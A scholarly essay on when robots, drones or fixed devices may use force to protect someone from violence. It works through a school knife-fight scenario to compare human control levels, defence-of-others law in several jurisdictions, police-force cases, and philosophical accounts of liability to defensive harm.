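# When a machine may use force to protect someone from violence

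## The question and the terms it needs

Criminal law almost everywhere lets a person use force against an attacker. *Justification*, an encyclopedia article on self-defence, describes defensive force as a defence to a criminal charge in all fifty US states and nearly every jurisdiction elsewhere. When the force protects someone other than the person using it, lawyers call it *defence of others*, whether a passer-by drags a mugger off his victim or a police officer shoots a gunman. Robots, drones and devices on a wall or ceiling can now apply force at the scene of an attack, and a few already carry weapons. Whether machines should use force to protect people, and who should decide, are questions for criminal law, moral philosophy and robotics. Much of the relevant writing comes from a separate debate about autonomous weapons in war.

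Suppose a machine in a school corridor has a camera and a canister of pepper gel. Pepper gel is a *less-lethal weapon*, a class of weapons designed to incapacitate but still able to kill. Two boys are struggling on the floor in front of the camera, and one of them is holding a knife. He may have come to kill the other boy, or he may be the victim, who got the knife away from his attacker two seconds ago and is afraid to let go. The camera image is the same either way. Officers are minutes away, and no adult is within reach.

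If the boy holding the knife is the attacker, the machine may save a life by spraying him with gel. If he has just disarmed his attacker, the gel blinds him when he may still need to defend himself. He is then a *mistaken target*, a person who is subjected to force but is not the attacker. If the machine does nothing, the outcome depends on which of the two is stronger.

### Robot self-defense

*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that help tends to arrive late. The attacker chooses the time and the victim. The victim needs seconds to understand what is happening, bystanders must consider their own safety, and the police have to travel. A robot already there for another task would not have to travel. The paper defines robot self-defense as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from an immediate physical threat by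 an attacker, when safe retreat is not possible.

The term is misleading because the robot defends a human being, not itself. Cooney and colleagues exclude robots that fight to save their own hardware, because their owners can repair or replace them. The term also doesn't cover people defending themselves *against* robots, which is a separate subject. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), for instance, describes a robot that keeps a careful distance behind someone walking home at night. The walker takes it for a stalker and might well hit it.

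The definition is narrow. Because it requires an immediate threat, it excludes force used to punish an attack that has ended or to forestall one that nobody has begun. Under the retreat condition, a robot that can get the victim out through a door should do that instead. Some courts give a human defender more room. In *Brown v. United States* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a man who reasonably believed himself in immediate danger of death or grievous injury could stand his ground, and that his failure to retreat was only one circumstance among others. "In its care" plainly fits a school's own machine and the school's pupils, but it fits a delivery robot that happened to be passing much less well. The definition leaves open who makes the decision and how much force the robot may use, which is a matter for the legal tests of necessity and proportionality.

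Cooney and colleagues also searched for earlier work. None of the 107 publications left after screening directly addressed self-defense as a secondary function of a social robot. Most of the evidence on the subject therefore comes from neighbouring fields, and applying it here requires some care.

### The machine, and the person in control of it

A *protective system* here means any robot, drone or fixed installation that can act physically to stop an attack on a person. Some, such as dedicated security and police robots, are built for confrontations, and their buyers have presumably thought about force. Cooney and colleagues are more interested in machines whose main job is something else, such as a care robot or a self-driving car. A robot of this sort might clean for 99 per cent of the time and defend someone once or twice in its working life. They prefer such machines for the practical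 reason that equipment kept only for emergencies tends to decay. Japanese developers built six prototype disaster robots after an accident at Tokai, but none was fit for use when the Fukushima plant failed ten years later. Money for maintenance had run out, and some of the robots had ended up as spare parts or museum pieces.

The general-purpose machine also has a drawback. Its designers normally build it never to hurt anyone, so somebody has to add an exception. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a car that could override the feature that stops it from running people over, for use against a violent carjacker. That override would be in the car all the time, even when there was no carjacker.

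Fixed devices are the third kind. Cooney and colleagues imagine a smart home that opens a door for the victim and raises a barrier in front of the attacker. In the school, the device might be a fire door or a nozzle in the ceiling. It cannot chase anybody or move around the two boys for a better view. For all three kinds of machine, the *deployer* is whoever put the machine in place, which may be a school, a police force or a householder.

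The more important distinction is how much a person is involved in a particular use of force. In a *remotely operated* system, a person at a distance selects the target and triggers the force. In a *supervised* system, the machine selects the target and proposes or begins to use force, and a person can approve or stop it. An *autonomous* system selects the target and uses force with no human decision about that act. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons in much the same way, as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. These categories don't depend on how the machine moves, so a robot that patrols the school by itself but sprays only when an operator selects a target and presses a button is remotely operated.

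"Supervised" can mean that the operator must approve the use of force or that she can only veto it. The difference matters when she is on another call or the connection drops. A machine that needs her approval will do nothing while the struggle goes on, whereas one that she can only veto will spray. Anyone who describes a system as having "a human in the loop" therefore still has to explain what happens when that human does not respond.

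A supervisor may also respond without adding anything to the machine's decision. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, warns that an operator shown a ranked list of targets may simply accept the top one unless she has the time and attention to deliberate. In the corridor, the equivalent would be a red outline round the boy with the knife and two seconds to press a button. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it technically has a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, but the supervision is so limited that he is in effect out of the loop. It seems right to classify protective systems the same way. There will be pressure to supervise them thinly, because one operator for many robots costs less than one for each. Cooney and colleagues mention that arrangement as a practical one.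 They also note that in partly automated cars, a driver who has stopped concentrating is slow to take over in an emergency.

### Justification and excuse

A court may acquit someone who used defensive force because the act was *justified*, meaning it was permissible, or because it was *excused*, meaning it was wrong but the person is not to blame. Self-defence is the usual example of a justification, while someone who kills because of an insane delusion has at most an excuse. Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a teaching text on criminal law, even calls self-defence desirable in the circumstances, and adds that by allowing it the law gives private persons a share in the state's usual monopoly on legitimate force.

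The difference between justification and excuse matters more to people who helped the defendant than to the defendant himself, since either defence clears him completely. The textbook section *§ 17.05 Justification versus Excuse* considers a person who supplies the gun for a killing. If the killing was justified self-defence, the supplier assisted a lawful act and has committed no crime. If the killer is excused because he was deluded, a sane supplier cannot, on the usual view, rely on that excuse, because it applies only to the person who had the delusion.

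A school that installs a protective system is in roughly the same position as the supplier of the gun. If the machine stops a real attacker with no more force than necessary, the force is justified and the school can share in that justification. If the machine sprays the wrong boy, the school cannot rely on the machine's excuse, because the machine has none. *Justification and Excuse* (Ferzan, 2011) describes excuses as assessments of the actor's blameworthiness, and no one can sensibly blame or forgive a pepper gel dispenser. Any excuse has to belong to a person, whether the operator, the designer, or whoever at the school signed for the system.

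Even justification is awkward to apply to a machine, because theorists disagree about what makes an act justified. Ferzan distinguishes objective, subjective and dual views. On an objective view, only the facts count, so force that was needed to stop a real attacker is justified regardless of what happened inside the device. On a subjective view, the actor's beliefs and reasons count. Applying this view to a machine means deciding whether a software score of 0.93 for "attacker" is a belief, or whether the relevant belief is the operator's or the deployer's. A dual view requires both the facts and the beliefs to justify the act.

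Errors make the problem harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask for the phone. Mistaking him for the murderer, she aims a shotgun at him. She acts permissibly relative to her evidence, but relative to the facts she is threatening a man who has done nothing to lose his right not to be shot. The boy who has just disarmed his attacker is in the twin's position. Many legal systems deal with such cases through *reasonable belief*, a belief about the threat that a reasonable person could hold on the facts then available, even if it proves wrong. Lawyers still dispute whether a reasonable mistake makes the act justified or only excused.

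This latitude comes partly from sympathy for people who fear for their lives. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brown* that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife", and it spoke of rules consistent with human nature. The machine in the corridor is not afraid. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons would not act out of fear or anger, but adds that they would also lack people's natural inhibition against killing or hurting one another. So we should make no allowance for panic when we judge what the machine did. We may still need to allow for ignorance, because the picture doesn't show who brought the knife to school, and a calm observer would know no more.

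The people who set the machine up had months for detached reflection, and they were in no danger when they chose how certain the software must be before it sprays. It seems fair to hold them to a stricter standard than a teacher who has to act on the spot, though how much stricter is hard to say. A remote operator falls somewhere in between, because she is in no danger herself but has as little time as the teacher would.

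### Civilian defence is not war

The rules for using force in a war differ from those in a school, and the difference affects nearly every argument about armed machines. In an armed conflict, a soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant for being a member of the opposing forces, even if the combatant is not threatening anyone at that moment. Nobody in a school has that status. If the boy with the knife is the attacker, the permission to use force on him comes from what he is doing. Philosophers call such a person *liable to defensive harm*, meaning that by his own conduct he has lost the right not to be harmed in defence of his victim. The permission ends once he drops the knife and lies still, because there is no longer an attack to stop.

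Human Rights Watch compares the two bodies of rules. Police may use force only where it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. In war, the parties must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not attack where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. "Proportionality" thus means different things in the two settings. A commander applying the wartime test counts harm to civilians but not to enemy soldiers, whereas in the corridor harm to the attacker must also be counted.

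Police officers are a special case among civilians. *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) notes that the state authorises them to use violent and even lethal force in certain circumstances, to keep the peace and to protect people from an immediate threat. Under the United Nations' Basic Principles of 1990, which Human Rights Watch quotes, officers may also use firearms to arrest a person who presents a threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent his escape. Defence of others does not extend that far, so if the attacker runs out of the corridor and away from everyone, a machine with no other authority has to let him go.

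Some objections to autonomous weapons apply almost unchanged in civilian life. The machine in the school has trouble telling an attacker from a victim, much as a soldier has trouble telling a fighter without a uniform from a civilian. Human Rights Watch raises the same difficulty about protests, doubting that an autonomous system could tell the person who started the violence from someone who hit back in self-defence.

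### Three questions that people run together

Two people who disagree about the corridor may be answering different questions. The first is whether anyone may use force there at all. That depends on the knife, the danger and the alternatives, and as far as those factors go, the answer is the same for a teacher as for a machine. The second is whether a machine may be used to apply the force. If an operator across town presses the button that makes the machine deliver the gel, a human has made the decision, but someone may still object to using a machine, even if the operator chose the right boy. The third is whether the machine may make the decision itself.

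Published positions differ on whether a machine may use force against people and how much human control it needs. According to Cooney and colleagues, Asaro advises against developing robots that can use violent and deadly force on people. That objection applies even when a trained officer controls the robot. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons systems that target people or that operate without meaningful human control. The ban would not cover a machine whose operator selects the target and presses the button herself. Cooney and colleagues would start with low levels of autonomy and raise them once the technology is mature and performs well enough, so they do not rule out letting a machine decide for itself to use force.

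A person can consistently think that someone should stop the boy with the knife, that an operator may do it from a distance, and that no machine should ever do it alone. But if nobody may use force on him, better software does not make it permissible for a machine to do so. Anyone who defends the autonomous machine therefore has to show first that the force is permissible and that a machine may deliver it.

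## The legal test for using force to defend another person

Most legal systems would use much the same test to decide whether someone may use force in the school corridor. The attack on the victim must be unlawful, and it must be under way or about to happen (*imminence*). There must be no less harmful way to protect the victim well enough (*necessity*), and the harm done must not be excessive for the harm prevented (*proportionality*). Courts also make some allowance for a defender who got the facts wrong. Legal systems agree fairly closely about imminence and necessity, but much less about proportionality and mistakes.

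Many American states start from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a draft that lawyers and judges wrote for legislatures to adapt. It has no legal force itself, but thirty-four state codes enacted between 1962 and 1983 drew on it to some extent. England has two overlapping defences, one from the common law and one from section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which allows reasonable force to prevent a crime. Section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* sets out how a court decides whether force was reasonable under either defence, and it counts defence of another person as self-defence. According to the Act's official notes, section 76 explains the existing test without changing it. Section 32 of the German Criminal Code defines self-defence as any defensive action necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or another.

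The rescuer need not know the victim. The common law once confined the right to defend others mainly to a person's own family and servants, but modern codes have dropped that condition. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-305* confirms that Hawaii, following the Model Penal Code, allows defence of others whatever the relationship between rescuer and victim. An operator who has never met either boy could rely on this rule. In England and under the Model Penal Code, a defender only has to point to some evidence that he acted in defence, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

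### An unlawful attack

Under the Code, force is unlawful if the person it is used against has not consented to it and it amounts to a crime or a civil wrong. The attacker's youth or mental incapacity makes no difference. A rescuer may use force to stop a nine-year-old with a knife, even if the child is too young to prosecute. People can consent to lesser violence, so two boys who have agreed to wrestle are not using unlawful force. Consent to death or serious injury does not count, so both sides in an agreed knife fight are using unlawful force.

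The person who struck first is not always the unlawful attacker. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* recounts *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and stepped back, and the man then came at him with a knife. The court held that Rowe had recovered his right to defend himself by stepping back. Someone relying only on a perfect recording of the kick would have identified the wrong man as the attacker, because the roles had changed by the time the other man used the knife. In the corridor, a rescuer would want to know how the boy came to be holding the knife, and would still have to apply some law to the answer.

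The Code withdraws the justification from a defender who sees the facts correctly but gets the law wrong, for example by thinking that a lawful arrest is an unlawful assault. This could matter a good deal for software. A supplier might program a machine to treat whichever boy strikes first as the attacker until the fight ends. The software may then classify every movement correctly and still direct force at someone in Rowe's position, because its designers misunderstood when an aggressor regains his right to defend himself. Under the Code's approach, the designers' honest belief in their rule would not justify that force.

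### Imminence and necessity

The Code requires the defender to believe that force is "immediately necessary" against unlawful force "on the present occasion". Force used in advance of an attack, or after the danger has passed, does not qualify. This test is slightly broader than a strict imminence rule because it depends on when the defender has to act. A hostage whose captor has promised to kill him tomorrow might use force tonight if tonight is his only chance. A struggle over a knife satisfies both rules. The end of the struggle is harder to handle, because a machine that is spraying gel at the attacker has to stop as soon as he gives up.

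Necessity covers both whether to use force and how much. If a shout or a closed door would protect the victim just as well, the rescuer should use that, but he need not choose a gentler method that would probably fail. Under the Code, a person may not use *deadly force* in his own defence if he knows he could retreat in complete safety, though he may generally stand his ground at home or at work. That rule would make little sense for a rescuer, who can nearly always save himself by walking away. The Code therefore requires him to retreat only if he knows this would make the victim completely safe. If the victim would have had a duty to retreat, the rescuer must also try to get the victim to leave, provided he knows that leaving would make the victim completely safe.

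In England the possibility of retreat is one factor in deciding whether the force was reasonable, and German law imposes no general duty to retreat. Each of these systems allows a rescuer to use force in more situations than the definition of robot self-defense that Cooney and colleagues proposed, which rules out any force when safe retreat is possible. A designer who follows their definition will stay within the law on retreat, but the robot won't use force to defend victims who could have left safely but didn't.

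The Code also treats confinement as a form of force. Someone who confines another person to protect a victim must take all reasonable measures to end the confinement as soon as he knows he safely can. Suppose a school installs an automatic fire door to separate an attacker from his victim. It would need to make sure that the door doesn't shut them in together. It would also need a way to find out when the danger is over, and someone to open the door.

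### Proportionality

The Code's proportionality rule mainly restricts deadly force, which is force that a person uses intending to cause death or serious bodily injury, or knowing that it creates a substantial risk of either. A rescuer may use deadly force only against a threat of death, serious bodily injury, kidnapping or rape. Firing a gun at someone always counts as deadly force, even if the shot misses, but drawing one to frighten him does not. The main limit on non-deadly force is that it must be necessary.

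English courts apply a more general standard, under which force is not reasonable if it was disproportionate on the facts as the defender believed them to be. The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes an exception for householders who confront someone they believe to be a trespasser. They fail this part of the test only if their force was *grossly* disproportionate. The exception does not help a school, since it covers dwellings and service accommodation. It may not help the owner of a home security robot much either, because it applies to force that the defendant uses "while in or partly in" the building. On that wording, it does not cover a householder who triggers the robot from a hotel abroad.

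Section 32 of the German code contains no such balance. Funk's *What U.S. Law Reformers Can Learn From Germany's Value-Explicit Approach To Self-Defense* describes a 1920s case in which a farmer shot and seriously injured a thief who was running off with a bag of fruit. The German Supreme Court held that the farmer had acted lawfully. Shooting was the only way to keep the fruit, and the court thought that someone defending right against wrong should not have to worry about disproportionate harm to the wrongdoer. Funk expects readers today, including Germans, to find the ruling too harsh. German courts have since refused the defence when the harm is extremely disproportionate, and they expect more restraint towards a child than towards an adult.

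German law does weigh harms when the victim is not an attacker. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, someone who injures an innocent person to avert a danger must show that the interest he protected *substantially* outweighed the one he damaged. A machine that sprays a bystander to reach the attacker would have to meet that stricter test for the harm to the bystander.

If the boy with the knife in the corridor is the attacker, using pepper gel to stop a potentially fatal stabbing is proportionate by any of these standards. The differences between them would matter if the machine saw one boy snatch another's phone.

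### When the rescuer is wrong about the facts

The American Law Institute based its test on what the defender actually believed. A person who honestly believes he must use force to save someone is justified even if he is mistaken. If he was reckless or negligent in forming that belief, he loses the defense, but only for crimes that can be committed recklessly or negligently. A rescuer who kills an innocent man through a careless mistake is not guilty of murder, which requires more than carelessness, but a jury could convict him of negligent homicide.

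The Code applies the same rule to someone who was negligent in "failing to acquire" knowledge that bore on whether the force was justified. This hardly affects a rescuer in a corridor, who has no time to learn more, but a school has plenty of time. If the school never finds out how often the software mistakes a boy who has just disarmed someone for an attacker, its ignorance seems to be the kind the provision describes. Even when force against the attacker is justified, the Code also leaves a defender who negligently injures a bystander open to prosecution for that injury.

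Several American legislatures rejected the sliding scale and required the defendant's belief to be reasonable. Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) adds "reasonably" where the Model Penal Code has only "believes", and the *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* defines "believes" as "reasonably believes". In those states, a defendant who makes an unreasonable mistake loses the whole defence.

English law is more lenient. Under section 76, a defendant may rely on any belief he genuinely held, even an unreasonable one, unless it resulted from voluntary intoxication. If the belief is absurd, the jury may doubt that he held it. The jury, not the defendant, then decides whether the force was reasonable given the facts as he believed them to be.

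Section 32 of the German Criminal Code requires an actual attack, so a person who wrongly believes there is one is not justified in using force. His mistake usually means that he did not commit the offence intentionally, and a court can then convict him only of a negligent offence, if he should have known better. The result resembles the Model Penal Code's, although German lawyers describe the act as wrong, while the American drafters described it as justified.

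### The older rule for rescuers

Courts once treated people who defended others more severely than people who defended themselves. Under the *alter-ego rule*, a rescuer had only as much right to use force as the person being helped. If that person had no such right, the rescuer was guilty of assault, even if the rescuer had reasonably believed otherwise.

The textbook section *§ 19.01 General Rule* gives the usual argument for the rule that a rescuer may not act on appearances alone. A passer-by sees a man attacking another and steps in to help, but the supposed attacker is an undercover police officer using lawful force to arrest someone who is unlawfully resisting. If the law lets the passer-by act on appearances, plain-clothes officers are exposed to violence from well-meaning strangers. Most American states have nevertheless abandoned the rule, largely under the influence of the Model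 Penal Code, and now let a rescuer use the force that reasonably appears necessary.

The choice between the rules determines who bears the risk when a scene is misleading. If a passerby mistakes a boy who has just disarmed his attacker for the attacker and sprays him, the passerby is guilty of a crime under the alter-ego rule but not under the modern rule, which leaves the boy to bear the harm. The modern rule makes sense if we want people to help strangers, since few would step in if they could go to prison for being misled.

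This reason is weaker for a machine, because fear of prosecution will not make it hesitate. Its deployer can also study misleading scenes in advance and decide whether the system handles them well enough. So there is some case for bringing the older rule back for deployers. But a school that faced criminal liability every time the machine targeted the wrong person, however careful the school had been, might well install nothing, and some pupils whom the machine would have saved would then be hurt. A duty to compensate the boy would avoid part of this problem, but that is a question of civil liability.

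### Rules for police officers

Police officers can rely on defence of others like anyone else, but because they act for the state, constitutional and human rights law also limits what they may do. These limits would not normally apply to a private householder's machine. Some version of them would probably apply to a public school's machine, even if the police were not involved, because the school is part of the state.

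In the United States, the main limit on police force is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures of the person. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot a fifteen-year-old burglary suspect, apparently unarmed, as he climbed a fence to get away. The Supreme Court held that police may not kill a suspect merely to stop him escaping. The officer needs good reason to believe that the suspect poses a threat of serious physical harm to the officer or others, and should give a warning where feasible. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) applied a standard of objective reasonableness to all force used in an arrest or stop. Courts judge the force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often have to make.

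It is debatable how much stricter this is than the ordinary test. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, observes that courts have in practice deferred considerably to officers who said they feared for their lives, even when the fear proved mistaken. An officer may also make arrests and need not retreat from someone who resists.

*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) removed one source of leniency. A Texas officer had stopped a driver over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, he jumped onto the door sill and, about two seconds later, shot and killed the driver. The lower courts had considered only the moment when the officer was in danger. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a court must look at all the circumstances, including the events leading up to that moment. It did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. For an armed machine, the lower courts'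 approach would have excluded nearly everything worth examining, because the important choices are made well before the final seconds.

International standards are clearer and stricter. Principle 9 of the United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) permits law enforcement officers to use firearms in defence of others only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but courts and human rights bodies often cite them. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds its member states, allows lethal force in defence of a person from unlawful violence when the force is no more than "absolutely necessary". This is a stricter standard than the reasonableness that English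 criminal law requires.

### A caretaker and an officer in the corridor

Suppose a school caretaker carrying pepper gel finds two boys grappling on the floor, one of them holding a knife. He believes that this boy is trying to stab the other. On that belief, an unlawful attack is under way. He shouts, but neither boy lets go. He could try to pull them apart, but no legal system requires him to put himself within reach of the knife. Spraying the boy is a modest harm compared with a stabbing. Every element of the test is met, and if the boy is the attacker, the caretaker has a complete defence.

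He has to rely on defence of others rather than on the school's authority over its pupils. The Code lets teachers use force to keep discipline, but not force that they know creates a substantial risk of extreme pain, and pepper gel seems unlikely to meet that condition.

Suppose the boy had just taken the knife from his attacker. In England the caretaker still has a defence, because he genuinely believed the boy was the attacker. Courts in New Jersey and Pennsylvania would acquit him if that belief was reasonable, which it probably was if he saw the scene for only two seconds. It would be less reasonable if the boy had been shouting that the knife wasn't his. Under the Code, ignoring the shout might make the caretaker negligent, and a German court would ask much the same question when deciding whether he had committed a negligent offence. Under the alter-ego rule, he would be guilty whatever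 he had heard.

An armed officer in the caretaker's place would have the same defence if she used the gel. If she fired her pistol, she would probably meet the *Garner* test, since she had reason to think that one boy was about to kill another. Because she had a canister of gel on her belt, Principle 9 would also require her to explain why the gel was not enough. It might not have been, because gel can take a few seconds to work and a stabbing can happen faster than that.

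If a dispatcher had told the officer before she arrived that the boy in the red jacket was the attacker, her belief would be easier to defend than the caretaker's. Someone would then have to examine what the dispatcher's claim was based on.

### Allowances for fear, haste and danger

The elements of the test apply fairly easily to force used by a machine, but the allowances that courts make for human defenders are more of a problem. In *Palmer v R* (1971), the Privy Council, which is Jamaica's final court of appeal, said that a person under attack cannot "weigh to a nicety" how much force he needs. If he did only what he honestly and instinctively thought necessary in a moment of "unexpected anguish", this is strong evidence that he acted reasonably. *Can I use force to defend myself against an intruder*, the law firm Stephensons' guide for householders, still quotes the passage. Section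 76 includes the points about weighing to a nicety and acting on instinct, but doesn't mention anguish. German law is more generous, and section 33 of its Criminal Code exempts a defender from punishment if he uses too much force out of confusion, fear or fright.

A deployer was not in the corridor and did not act on instinct, so it can hardly claim either the evidential benefit of *Palmer* or the excuse in section 33. A remote operator might, because she may be frightened for the boy, and section 33 does not specify whose safety she must fear for. The provision seems intended to cover someone like her if she holds the button down two seconds too long because she is watching a child being stabbed.

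Joh asked whether the law should recognise a narrower range of reasonable force for police robots than for human officers. Courts defer to officers because human judgement is fallible under stress, and a robot does not feel stress. She left the question open, but Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari offer a way of answering it in *Regulating Police Robots*. They separate rules that constrain the police from rules that empower them. The constraints mostly carry over to robots, because an arbitrary search is just as harmful when a machine carries it out. Many of the powers exist because officers put themselves in danger and have to decide quickly, so extending powers to robots needs a fresh justification.

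The clearest example is the protective frisk. An officer who has stopped someone on reasonable suspicion may pat down his clothing for weapons to keep the officer safe. A remotely operated robot doesn't need that protection, so there is little reason to let it frisk anyone. Police may also shoot back at a man who fires on them, but this does not justify shooting a man who fires on a robot. The robot is property, and *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* adds that it has no right of its own to self-preservation. If the boy in the corridor swings his knife at the robot, it may not treat the swing as an attack on a person.

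The argument works less well for defence of others than for frisks, because the victim is still there when the officer is removed. The boy on the floor is in as much danger, and has as little time, whether a caretaker or a nozzle is used to protect him. Isaacs and colleagues allow for this in discussing the sweep of a house that officers may carry out during an arrest. The sweep can protect other people in the building as well as the officers, so they suggest allowing a robot to do it if there is reason to believe that others are present.

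The same distinction can be applied to *Palmer*. Part of its allowance is for the defender's nerves, and a deployer has no claim to that part. Another part exists because nobody can know exactly how much force will stop an attacker, and too little may leave the victim dead. A deployer could fairly claim some margin for that reason, but it would have to choose the margin in advance and be able to defend it as a policy. For example, the fact that one second of spray often fails would be the right kind of reason for setting a machine to spray for three seconds, though it might not be sufficient.

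The allowance for reasonable mistakes also still applies in part, because it does not depend on fear. An operator with four seconds to choose can also claim the allowance for split-second judgement in *Graham*, but the people who set the machine's threshold cannot, even if the machine then applies it in a fraction of a second.

### Force planned in advance

European human rights law already has a way of judging people who plan a use of force that others carry out. In March 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off with a remote control. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers thought they were reaching for the remote control and fired. The suspects were unarmed and had no remote control, and there was no bomb in the car they had parked in Gibraltar.

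In *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the soldiers' actions did not in themselves breach Article 2, because they honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had breached the article by failing to plan the operation so as to keep lethal force to what was absolutely necessary. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have arrested them at the border. They had made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had passed working hypotheses to the soldiers as if they were certain. The soldiers had also been trained to shoot to kill once they opened fire, which the court thought fell short of the care it expected of law enforcement officers.

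Each of these criticisms could also apply to the design of a protective system. A school that could have locked the door or put a guard there may have missed a safer opportunity to intervene. Software that outlines one boy in red on the basis of a doubtful classification presents a hypothesis to the operator as a fact. A fixed response that always empties the canister resembles a soldier's drill. Programming is a form of planning, so it is fair to ask of it what the court asked of the planners in London and Gibraltar.

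The comparison has limits. Article 2 concerns lethal or potentially lethal force, so it would apply much more readily to an armed drone than to a gel dispenser. The nine dissenting judges also warned against hindsight, because after a death it is easy to find a decision that would have prevented it. A deployer could make the same complaint about any threshold that let one bad case through. The complaint is weaker for a deployer than for the officials in 1988, who were dealing with a single operation and a few days' intelligence. A school's settings apply to every struggle in front of the camera for as long as the machine is there, and the school can test them on recorded or staged fights before anyone gets hurt.

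*McCann* also depended on the court being able to assess the soldiers' beliefs. A court could similarly assess a remote operator's beliefs, and could clear her while finding fault with the system she was using. When an autonomous machine sprays the wrong boy, nobody holds an honest belief about him at the time, so the court could assess only the planning.

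## Whether a machine may step in, and whether anyone must

A court can apply the test for defence of others without asking why anyone may harm an attacker. Philosophers have asked, and their answers matter here because some depend on the defender having a life of his own to protect, which a machine does not have. They disagree most about the *innocent attacker*, a person who really is attacking someone but is not to blame for it. Suppose the boy with the knife in the school corridor is in a psychotic episode and believes that the other boy is a demon, or is only six years old. Under the Model Penal Code, neither fact reduces what a rescuer may do to stop him, but several moral theories imply otherwise.

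### Why it is permissible to harm an attacker

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a man chasing you around a meadow in a truck, trying to run you down. You have an anti-tank gun, and nothing else will stop him. Nearly everyone agrees that you may fire. She then supposes that a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and she thinks you may still fire. You have a right that the driver not kill you, he will violate it if he kills you, and he will kill you unless you kill him. She concludes that he has no right that you not kill him. The argument doesn't depend on blame, so it also covers the boy in a psychotic episode. Thomson even extends it to a man who is pushed off a cliff and will crush you unless you deflect him to his death.

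Her account also explains some limits on defence. You may not push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save yourself, because he was not going to violate your rights. A thief is about to violate your right to your wallet, but that right is too weak to justify killing him.

Critics reply that a falling boulder violates nobody's rights, and that a man falling off a cliff has no more control than the boulder over where he lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly defends Thomson by noting that people can fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend. The philosopher Helen Frowe's objection is harder to answer. If someone maliciously blocks your only exit from a burning building, you may presumably use force on him. If blame and choice are irrelevant, you may do the same to a person who has fainted in the doorway. But Thomson denies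 that you may kill an innocent person who is merely in the way.

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argues that a person becomes liable to defensive harm by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. A person can be responsible without being to blame. McMahan's example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is responsible because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a small risk to others. If one of the two must die, McMahan thinks it fairer that the driver should. But if a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable when he goes to make a call, because he had no reason to expect any danger.

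On this view, the boy in a psychotic episode keeps his full right not to be harmed, because he is no more responsible for the danger than the man falling off the cliff. A six-year-old is probably somewhere between not responsible and fully responsible. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* classes an infant's intrusion on another person's rights as neither just nor unjust, because it does not come from a sufficiently autonomous choice, but a six-year-old understands a little about knives. McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree, which at least allows for such a child to be partly liable.

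McMahan knows that most people would allow you to kill an innocent attacker, and he thinks they are wrong. A more damaging objection is that his account puts great weight on very small differences. The driver faced a tiny chance of killing someone and the man with the phone an even smaller one, yet only the driver is liable to be killed. The account also seems harsh on people who had to act. A teacher who makes a reasonable mistake and sprays the boy who has just disarmed his attacker is responsible for an unjust threat. McMahan's account makes her liable to some force in return, even though she ought to have intervened given her evidence. It seems unfair to describe her as a gambler who lost, because she hardly had a choice about taking the risk. That description better fits the school that bought an automatic system.

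Jonathan Quong, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, agrees that responsibility is necessary for liability but denies that it is enough. The person posing the threat must also treat someone as though she lacked a right that she has. The careful driver doesn't do this, because nobody has a right that others refrain from prudent driving. The teacher does, because spraying the boy would be acceptable only if he had lost his right not to be sprayed. David Clark objects that this leaves out people who ought to be liable. Someone who mistakenly believes that his action endangers nobody has made no mistake about anyone's rights, yet he may be about to kill someone.

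Since an innocent attacker isn't liable on Quong's account either, Quong needs another reason for letting the victim fight back. He holds that each of us may give our own life extra weight, and that this *agent-relative prerogative* sometimes permits us to infringe another person's rights. This permission is difficult to limit to attackers. Thomson asks whether a starving prisoner may eat a baby his captors have put in the cell, and if the prisoner's survival is what counts, it is hard to see why he may not. Quong adds further principles to protect bystanders, but critics dispute whether they work.

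### The lesser evil and the innocent attacker

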